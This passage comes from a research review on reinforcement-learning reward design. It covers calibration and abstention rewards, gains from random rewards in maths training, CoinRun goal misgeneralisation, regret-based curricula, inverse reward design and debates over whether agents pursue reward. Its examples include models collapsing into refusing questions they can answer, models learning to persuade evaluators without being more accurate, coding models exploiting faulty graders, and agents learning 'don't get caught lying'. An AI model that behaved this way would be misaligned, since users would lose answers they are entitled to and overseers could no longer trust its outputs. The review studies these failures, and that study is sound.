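| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Correctness and squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |
| Squared error only | 0% | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

The calibrated reward barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, where the margin of error is about 3 points. The model in the last row started from the one trained on correctness and learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Such answers are perfectly calibrated but useless, so calibration error means little without accuracy.

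Much of the improvement comes from the reward rather than the instructions. When Damani and colleagues took the model trained only on correctness and told it to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibrated reward had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

The calibrated reward also lowered the error with other models, though by varying amounts. On HotpotQA, the error was 0.09 instead of 0.38 with OLMo-2-7B, and 0.23 instead of 0.36 with Qwen3-8B, with less than a point of accuracy lost in each case. In a separate experiment on mathematics problems, the error was 0.10 instead of 0.26, at nearly the same accuracy. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

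### When the model stops answering

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training with the three-valued score can teach a model to refuse questions it knows the answers to. The derivation of the threshold doesn't reveal this problem.

One of their simulations includes a mix of questions in which the model has a 90 per cent chance of answering correctly on half and a 20 per cent chance on the rest. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, answering earns an average of 0.6 on an easy question and −2.2 on a hard one. The best policy answers only the easy questions and averages 0.3 across the mix. A model that starts by answering everything averages −0.8, so training makes it less likely to answer. If the model could adjust its behaviour on each question separately, it would end up close to the best policy. But the questions share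 the model's parameters, so losses on hard questions also make it less likely to answer easy ones.

Once the model rarely answers, it is rarely rewarded for answering easy questions, so it has little chance to learn to answer them. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model doesn't fix this. If P is the probability of answering, the gradients from both the reward and the drift penalty contain the factor P(1 − P), which vanishes as P approaches 0. The average reward rises from −0.8 towards 0 as the model answers less often, so the training curve looks like progress.

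Che and colleagues confirmed this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. When forced to answer, the model got 94 to 97 per cent of 500 test questions right. Yet in all three runs, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard training questions and kept everything else the same, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

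They chose the mix so that answering everything would be a losing strategy. The model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so refusals in free text remain untested. GRPO can add a further error when only one attempt in a group gives an answer. In that case, GRPO's rescaling cancels the size of the penalty, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50 per cent, whatever the designer intended.

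*KARL* (2026) found that a reward for correctness alone suppressed abstention entirely, while fixed scores of +1, 0 and −1 led to what it calls abstention collapse. Groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions had the most influence on what the model learned about abstaining, and in these groups abstentions always have the higher reward. However, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports, from experiments on several models and datasets, that adjusting the abstention reward gives effective control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. These results are compatible if the questions in the successful runs were easy enough that answering had a higher average reward than abstaining, which is how Che and colleagues explain earlier successes with such scores.

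Two proposals make the abstention reward depend on the question. *TIAR* (2026) gives 1 for abstaining when every attempted answer in the group is wrong and 0 when half are right. Answering also earns 0 on average when half are right, so the threshold stays at 50 per cent. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, first estimates the model's chance of success on each question and gives a larger reward for refusing when that chance is low. It then adjusts the reward during training if the model refuses too often or too seldom. Both methods are more complicated than using a single score for every question.

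Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report a confidence, then withholding low-confidence answers only in deployment. Their reward resembles that of Damani and colleagues, but gives correctness twice the weight of the squared error in confidence. With equal weights, a model whose confidence matches its chance of success, p, earns an average reward of p². Raising p from 5 to 10 per cent then adds only 0.0075 to the reward, while raising it from 85 to 90 per cent adds 0.0875. Doubling the weight on correctness adds a further 0.05 to both gains, so the model has more to gain from improving on hard questions.

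With this reward, the small model's accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent, and the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47 to about 80 per cent. Che and colleagues measured confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not hold for confidence stated in words.

### What depends on the questions and the grader

The formulas hold for any p, but a model can learn to tell a high p from a low one only if its training questions include both. Damani and colleagues edited HotpotQA to provide this mix. They kept both necessary paragraphs in a third of the training questions, removed one in another third, and removed both in the rest. On held-out questions edited the same way, the trained model's accuracy was 44.4 per cent, compared with 62.1 per cent on questions with both paragraphs. Its calibration error was still only 0.08, because its confidence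 mostly fell when evidence was missing.

The share of hard questions also determines whether the three-valued score is safe to train on, because the collapse happens only when answering every question scores below zero on average, which isn't rare. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which at least 33 of the 36 or more leading models tested scored below zero with a penalty of only 1.

Grader errors shift the threshold, and their frequency depends on the kind of question. Suppose a grader accepts a fifth of all wrong answers. An answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right then has a 76 per cent chance of being accepted. A model trained with a penalty of 3 should therefore give that answer, even though the designer wanted 75 per cent certainty. Stated confidence likewise becomes an estimate of the chance that the grader will accept the answer. One HotpotQA question asks for the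 nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, with the reference answer "Lithuanian-born French". The trained model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4, which a grader that requires an exact match marks wrong. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, because grading errors on other problems could make training unstable.

Calibration carried over only partly to other subjects, and the average error of 0.21 combines overconfidence on some datasets with underconfidence on others. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model trained on HotpotQA was right 12 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.34, mostly from overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91 per cent of the time and had an error of 0.30, mostly from underconfidence. The model trained only on correctness had an error of just 0.09 on CommonsenseQA because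 it claimed near-certainty everywhere and these questions were easy.

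## Random rewards in mathematics training: when the score hardly depends on the reward

If a coin flip decides whether each attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0, every policy has the same expected return, so the reward favours none of them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) nevertheless trained a language model on mathematics problems with coin-flip rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

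### Five rewards for the same model

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that specialises in mathematics, and kept the training settings the same for each reward. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of the problems in the MATH-500 test.

| Reward | What earns 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | An answer that matches the true one | +29.1 |
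| Majority vote | An answer that matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | An answer that matches the majority answer, on problems where the majority is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | Half of all attempts, by chance | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer written inside a box | +13.8 |

The incorrect reward required a smaller set of problems, so the tasks in that comparison differ slightly, as well as the reward. A model that maximised this reward would get all its training problems wrong. Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why the reward still helped. First, many wrong majority answers were close to the true ones, so the reward often went to largely sound reasoning. Second, an attempt needs a readable final answer to match any label, so the incorrect reward works partly like the format reward.

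Llama and OLMo models improved little with the format, incorrect and random rewards, and some got worse. The results also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, whose competition questions were written after the training data for all these models was collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Solving problems in code

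Shao and colleagues propose that training strengthens habits the model already has. Before training, 65 per cent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code. The model had no way to run the code, so it predicted the output. It was right in 60.9 per cent of the answers with code and 28 per cent of those without. (The paper also gives 35 per cent for answers without code, but only 28 fits the overall accuracy of 49.4 per cent.) After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6 per cent.

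We can estimate how much this switch contributes by assuming that the model solves newly switched problems as often as it solved the others in code. Its accuracy would then rise to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28, or about 59.5 per cent, a gain of 10 points and roughly half of what random rewards produced. In the researchers' own breakdown, averaged over several rewards, 58 per cent of the gain came from problems where the model switched from words to code.

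Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" also induced the habit of using code, without any training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. One OLMo model used code in 98 per cent of its answers but was more accurate without it. The format reward made this model worse, but when the reward also required an answer without Python, its accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points.

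Writing code can't be the only habit involved. With Python forbidden, the format reward no longer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score, but the reward for incorrect answers still raised it as much as before.

### How clipping could favour old habits

It is still unclear why a random reward would strengthen any habit. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, so it makes about half the attempts more likely and the rest less likely. When most attempts use code, code is common among both the rewarded and the penalised ones.

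Shao and colleagues attribute the bias to clipping, the limit GRPO places on each update. At the usual setting, the algorithm stops reinforcing a token once its probability reaches 1.2 times the old value, and stops suppressing it once the probability falls to 0.8 times the old value. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, show with two examples how this could favour tokens that are already likely:

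- A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Above 0.6, only updates that lower the probability still count, and below 0.4, only those that raise it. The two effects roughly cancel.
- A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit ever applies, and its effect is to raise the probability.

When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved the score. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the same model's score sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

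This calculation doesn't settle the matter, because the unclipped part averages zero under random rewards, while even a small bias can accumulate if its direction stays the same. The conflicting experiments are a more serious problem for the clipping explanation. Shao and colleagues report that runs without clipping vary widely by chance, so a few runs could support either conclusion. In their revised abstract of February 2026, they still attribute the gains to clipping, but add that the gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

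### Problems the model had seen before

Wu and colleagues argue that the main cause is contamination, meaning the test problems were in the model's training data. They gave models only the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's figures fell to 0 and 2 per cent.

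The researchers then wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions the model couldn't have memorised. They trained on 700 expressions with five calculation steps and tested on another 300, then did the same with ten steps. The answers often had long decimals, so the correct reward gave partial credit for being close.

With this graded reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and overtook the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, which faded on the ten-step problems, and inverting the reward made performance collapse. The correctness of the reward mattered here, although a graded reward also carries more information per attempt than a right-or-wrong one. The model may also have fewer useful habits to strengthen in arithmetic than in competition mathematics.

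Some of the gain on MATH-500 requires no training. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, substantially lowers the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent improvement from training only brings the score back to its level without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the team behind the random-reward experiments, reports that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised the score by 19.4 per cent. If this means percentage points, as similar figures in the team's paper do, the gain is almost as large as the one from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the scores in several such papers with standardised evaluations, argue that training should at least improve scores more than better prompting does.

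Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. During training on incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity fell on the MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, including the questions. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. The researchers traced the retrieval of answers to layers 18 to 20 by copying internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one. Strengthening or weakening certain neurons in those layers raised or lowered the score on contaminated tests.

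Yan and colleagues partly assume their conclusion, because they treat any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorised. Some answers may have changed only because the model learned the required format. They suggest this explanation themselves for a small gain on LiveMathBench, where the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards.

### Gains on new problems

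Contamination can't explain every gain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated word problems and OLMo-2-7B, a model in which Yan and colleagues found no sign of memorised tests. They compared two saved versions of the model, one from the end of general training on mostly web text and a later one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected material.

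Both versions learned from exactly the same attempts, with the same coin flips as rewards. Each row of the table summarises 16 runs.

| Version that made the attempts | Version that learned | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Accuracy after, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
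| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same attempts and rewards, so the difference must come from the model that was learning.

The best runs make random rewards look more effective than they are. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, which means the other 15 gained only about 0.4 on average. Picking the best run by its test score also uses information about correct answers that the reward doesn't contain. The average gain of 13.7 points in the last row is better evidence that random rewards can help.

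Mao and colleagues also trained an even later version on prompts in which random tokens replaced the question. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The reward was uninformative in both cases, so the difference came from the instructions, which are part of the task environment.

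Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the model's strength. They found gains in a distilled Llama model, one trained to imitate a stronger model. They argue that strong models are more likely to benefit because random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers. To make this precise, they compare the total reward above the group mean that correct attempts receive under correct and under random rewards. If n of G attempts are correct, random rewards reduce this total by an average of

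n(G − n)/G

With 12 correct attempts out of 16, the loss is 3. The total under correct rewards is also 12 × (1 − 12/16) = 3, so random rewards give correct answers no net advantage on average, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why the scores of strong models fluctuate less, but not why they rise. Chen and colleagues also note that the distilled model's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so its gains there could come from memorisation.

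Not everyone has reproduced the gains. Chen and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, calls the effect of random rewards an open question because the studies use different models, prompts and clipping.

There is good evidence that contamination explains the gains of Qwen models on MATH-500, but it doesn't explain OLMo-2's gains on new problems. Clipping is less well supported as an explanation, since Chen and colleagues found gains without it. Nearly all the results fit the idea that training draws on abilities a model already has, but nobody has shown why random updates would strengthen good behaviors more often than bad ones.

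### An earlier case from recorded data

A wrong reward can also do little harm in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recordings of past behaviour. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li and colleagues, 2023), published two years before the random-reward experiments, reports that such agents often behaved well and safely even when every reward was zero or had its sign reversed.

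The effect comes from both the algorithm and the data. Offline algorithms are typically pessimistic, which means they treat actions missing from the recordings as bad. This gives the agent an incentive to stay in situations the recordings cover. If the recordings show a robot walking and stop whenever it falls, the agent can stay within them only by continuing to walk, even if the reward is zero everywhere. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the data, an agent learns a nearly optimal policy from any reward in a given class, even if the class doesn't contain the true reward.

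In this case, the choice of recordings shapes much of the behaviour that designers expect the reward to shape. Agents that learn by acting are usually much more sensitive to reward design, because they don't have this incentive to stay close to recorded behaviour.

### Controls for comparing rewards

Correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Only the difference of 7.7 points is evidence that the correctness of the reward helped. Without a random-reward control, researchers would have attributed all 29.1 points to correctness. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls, along with tests on several model families. Because random rewards can occasionally produce a very large gain, researchers should run the control many times and compare averages.

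On very easy or very hard problems, a coin flip also produces an update more often than a real reward does, because it rarely gives every attempt in a group the same score. A closer control would shuffle the real rewards among the attempts in each group. This keeps the number of successes the same and removes only the connection between an attempt and its reward. Wang's shuffled predictions in the household tasks were a similar control.

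Testing other model families shows whether a gain depends on one model's existing behaviour. When Shao and colleagues retested two published training methods, one based on majority votes and the other on a single example, both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others. Researchers also need to test on problems written or generated after the model was trained, because otherwise they may credit the reward for answers the model had memorised. Even with new problems, they should first measure how well the model does with a good prompt before reinforcement learning.

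Several of the GRPO comparisons described earlier lack some of these controls. For example, Jayadas and colleagues compared exact-match rewards with partial credit on a single small Qwen model, without a random reward as a baseline. Their result may hold for other models, but the experiment can't show that.

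## CoinRun: a correct reward and a wrongly learned goal

A correct reward can still train an agent to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a simple video game called CoinRun.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to collect a coin at the far right, and it dies if it hits an obstacle on the way. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on many thousands of them.

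Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal.

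### Running past the coin

An agent that runs to the end sometimes touches the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

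Langosco and colleagues also tested which goal the agent had learned instead. It might have been heading for the end wall or just moving right, so they made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time.

The training algorithm uses a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. Training on the same reward had therefore produced a policy that moved right and a critic that assigned high value to the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

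The researchers found similar failures in other games. In one, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth collecting every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

To tell a wrong goal from a loss of ability, the researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for a particular square, or it follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is directly in front of it. They tested this method on example paths in a grid where the goal or the starting point had moved. A path to the goal's old position had a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from an agent with a goal, compared with 7 per cent for a mostly random path.

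### The same reward in every training level

The table compares two policies, assuming that both survive the obstacles.

| Levels | Reward for going to the coin | Reward for running to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Training: coin at the right-hand end | 10 | 10 |
| Test: coin in a random place | 10 | 10 if the coin happens to be in the way, otherwise 0 |

In training, no change to the reward's scale or density could have separated the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level. If the coin had been worth 1,000, a policy pursuing either goal would have earned 1,000. A dense reward for getting closer to the coin would also have rewarded getting closer to the end, because the coin was there. If the designer had replaced the coin detector with a program that detects the end of the level, the rewards would have been the same at every step, so training with the same random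 seed would have produced the same agent.

A different reward might still change which goal the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the real goal or give more frequent feedback, and the form of the reward could influence this. But the reward would contain no information favouring the coin, so any improvement would be luck.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere. A training method may then produce an agent with the wrong goal if it guarantees only that the agent is capable and behaves optimally in training.

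### Moving the coin during training

The designer can fix the problem by changing the training levels. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of them, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and moving it more often helped further. The reward function was the same, but running to the end now sometimes earned no reward.

This weak signal was enough to change what the agent learned. If a policy that runs to the end still gets 55.5 per cent of the moved coins, then moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels makes it miss about 0.9 per cent of all coins.

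Varying the coin's position within a small part of each level can be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level. But a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues required more variation. They trained an agent to find cheese placed at random within a region in one corner, and it kept relying on the corner unless the region was quite large.

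### Choosing levels by regret

In CoinRun, the researchers knew which feature to vary. A designer who doesn't know what the agent will mistake for the goal needs another way to find useful levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets.

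In one of their tasks, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in a fraction α of the training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training can end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, it can end with this one whenever α is at most ε. With α at 1 per cent, the mouse that ignores the cheese may average 0.99.

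Suppose an adversary chooses the levels to make the agent's regret as large as possible, and training tries to minimise that regret. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy has zero regret on every level. Any policy within ε of this optimum has an average regret of at most ε whatever levels the adversary chooses, so the same bound holds for any mix of these levels that the agent meets after training. A mouse that always goes to the corner doesn't meet this bound, because the adversary can choose mazes that all have the cheese elsewhere.

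Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training on random levels with two practical approximations of this adversary. The first stores levels with high estimated regret, trains the agent on them and keeps checking new random levels for ones with higher estimated regret. The second, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. They used three tasks: finding cheese in a corner, finding cheese that usually lies on a dish, and the game with keys and chests. The reward stayed the same within each task.

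When trained on random levels, agents learned the right goal in the corner and chest tasks only if about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the wrong one, though about 1 per cent was enough in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent, and some with less. The best of these methods succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000.

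However, the best version calculated the exact highest possible return for each level, which is rarely possible outside small grids. A more realistic version used the highest return the agent had achieved on the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random levels in the chest task. When chests are rare, the agent rarely gets a high return by chance, so the estimate can make a useful level look fully learned.

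The method also needs a way to produce levels where the cheese isn't in the corner. If the cheese is in the corner in every training level, the adversary has no such level to choose. In that case, ACCEL could prevent the failure only if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner.

### Levels the agent never solves

Work published in 2026 has concentrated on better ways to score levels. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) criticises a common regret estimate for scoring levels highly when the agent does better than expected, because agents usually do worse than expected on challenging levels. Its own estimate measures how much worse the agent does than expected, and using it improved general performance. The experiments didn't test whether agents learned the wrong goal.

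*Frontier Learning* (2026) uses regret to choose reasoning problems for language models. If a model succeeds in s of n attempts at a problem, the estimated regret is 1 − s/n, or zero if s = 0. Other researchers avoid regret, and *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an argument that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are sparse. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead scores levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability is highest for levels the agent solves half the time.

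The table shows these scores for a level that the agent could always solve if it pursued the right goal, with the success rate in eight attempts taken as the true rate.

| Successes in 8 attempts | True regret | Estimated regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is a problem for correcting wrong goals, because an agent that always runs past the coin has a success rate of zero on levels where the coin is out of its way. The agent most needs to train on these levels, but both practical scores do not distinguish them from impossible ones. Skipping levels with a zero success rate makes sense for fast learning, but correcting a wrong goal requires that the agent sometimes reach the coin by chance or that the designer know the level is solvable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that nobody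 had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

### Lava outside the designer's plans

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is still correct in the rare levels that the adversary finds. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a case where it isn't. An engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt, and writes a reward that works well on both. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, and drives through it.

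Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. In symbols, the probability that a designer with true reward r* writes the reward r is proportional to

exp(β × average true return of the behaviour that r produces in the design environment)

where a larger β means a more skilled designer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the possible true ones. Since the design environment contains no lava, a true reward that heavily penalises lava explains the designer's choice just as well as one that ignores it. The robot should therefore remain uncertain about lava but fairly confident about grass.

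The robot can use this uncertainty to plan cautiously. Suppose it earns 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. A shortcut takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes eight steps and avoids it.

| True value of a lava square | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as the written reward implies | 6 | 2 |
| −20 | −14 | 2 |
| +20 | 26 | 2 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally chooses the shortcut, but one that compares the worst cases takes the detour, which is worth 2 whatever the value of lava.

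Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in grid worlds. The design map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. Robots using their method entered lava less often than robots that optimised the reward as written, even when the robots had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. The task became much harder when the reward depended on a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could classify lava as the target.

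A cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question. Their method requires the robot to know which environment the reward was designed for, and to have a set of candidate rewards that includes a good approximation to the true one. They tested it only in simple grids, with rewards that were weighted sums of features.

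### Telling the two failures apart

The CoinRun agent and the robot in the lava both behave well in familiar surroundings and badly in new ones. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by the reward that the bad behaviour receives. The CoinRun agent gets a low reward when it runs past the coin, so the reward is right and the policy is wrong. The robot gets a high reward for crossing the lava, so its policy is doing what a wrong reward encourages.

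The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation. For a wrongly specified goal, it cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them more accurate. A coding model that exploits a faulty grader is also responding to a wrong reward.

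The two failures need different remedies. More training on levels with a moved coin corrects the CoinRun agent, but more training on maps with lava would only make the robot better at using lava as a shortcut. Choosing levels by regret could make this worse. If the robot avoided lava, its regret under the faulty reward would be highest on maps where the lava shortcut saves the most time, so the adversary would choose those maps.

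### What reward does to an agent's goals

CoinRun also bears on a dispute about whether agents come to pursue reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning generally won't primarily value their reward signal. Turner also argues that reward makes some of the agent's computations more likely to happen again during training, so it shouldn't be read as a statement of how good each outcome is.

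Turner argues that if a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, this strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has never been rewarded for trying to press it, so it has no particular reason to seize it. Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must favour agents that want reward. If an agent gets reward only at a goal that is also the only red object, training selects equally for reaching red objects, which is the same ambiguity as in CoinRun.

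Mathematical guarantees that an agent will learn the optimal policy typically require it to try every action often enough. Turner points out that agents in the real world won't do this, since some actions would destroy them. He later limited the post's scope to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning. PPO, the algorithm that Langosco and colleagues used, is one of these methods.

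Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Turner's post. He argued that an agent with a good understanding of the world will get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour choosing actions for their expected reward, unless reward and task completion match perfectly, which he considers an extremely strong condition. For example, if people rate an agent's work, the agent may always do slightly better by predicting what they will rate highly.

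Steven Byrnes replied that the order of events matters. If reward and task completion coincide early in training, the agent may come to want to complete the task. Once it understands its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Other commenters doubted that this would work if reward and task completion always differed slightly.

Whether an agent maximises reward also depends on its type. A commenter on another post, *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong*, notes that programs that search through possible futures, such as AlphaGo-style systems, maximise reward directly. Turner agreed with several of the commenter's points and repeated that AIXI, a theoretical agent with reward maximisation built in, does maximise reward.

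CoinRun supports the narrower point that a high reward in training doesn't guarantee that an agent pursues what the designer rewarded. It can't show what a more capable agent would do, because its agent could influence its reward only by playing the game. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers know comparatively little about how a series of training stages shapes an agent's behaviour in new environments.

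In 2025, Byrnes argued that reward function design deserves to be a research field. He complained that reinforcement learning textbooks devote a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and hundreds of pages to how to maximise it. Yet a tiny change to the reward can completely change the result. For example, a program for the board game Othello that gets +1 for losing and −1 for winning learns to lose.

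Byrnes doesn't think the reward function, which is a piece of code, determines the motivations an agent develops in training. His example is a person who avoids an addictive drug because they have learned to value other things, even though the drug would produce a strong reward in the brain. He expects such learned values to guide the decisions of agents that plan, and these values can differ from the reward in unfamiliar situations.

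Turner instead advises researchers to stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and to concentrate on what training builds inside the agent. The two positions are largely compatible, since a designer can choose a reward for its effect on what the agent learns. Byrnes studies compassion and pride in people for clues about which rewards might have good effects, but says he doesn't have a solution.

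Byrnes's main worry is a harder version of the CoinRun problem. If a designer penalises an agent for lying, the penalty applies only when someone detects the lie. "Don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" therefore earn the same reward in every training episode. In CoinRun, the designer could separate the intended goal from the learned one by moving the coin, because the reward still depended on whether the agent reached it. A new environment can separate honesty from undetected lying only if it lets the grader detect lies it would otherwise miss. Byrnes therefore wants researchers to consider rewards that depend on what happens inside the agent's network as well as on its behaviour.

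## Simulated robots: removing the shaping of the reward and of the environment in turn

In CoinRun, moving the coin corrected what the agent had learned. Robotics engineers also change the training environment, but mostly to get the agent to learn at all. *Position* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024) argues that having to make these changes is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning for more kinds of robot task.

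Engineers usually leave the learning algorithm unchanged. In IsaacGymEnvs, a collection of simulated robot tasks, simple neural networks learn with standard algorithms at their default settings, but people have adjusted the observations, actions, starting positions, episode endings and reward by hand for each task. Park and colleagues call these adjustments environment shaping and treat reward shaping as one part of it.

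### Modelling the world and shaping it

Park and colleagues distinguish shaping from modelling, which makes the simulation resemble the place where the robot will work. For a robot that unloads dishwashers, an engineer might build several simulated dishwashers with dishes in plausible positions. Shaping then makes these simulations easier to learn from, for example by rewarding the robot for moving its gripper towards a plate.

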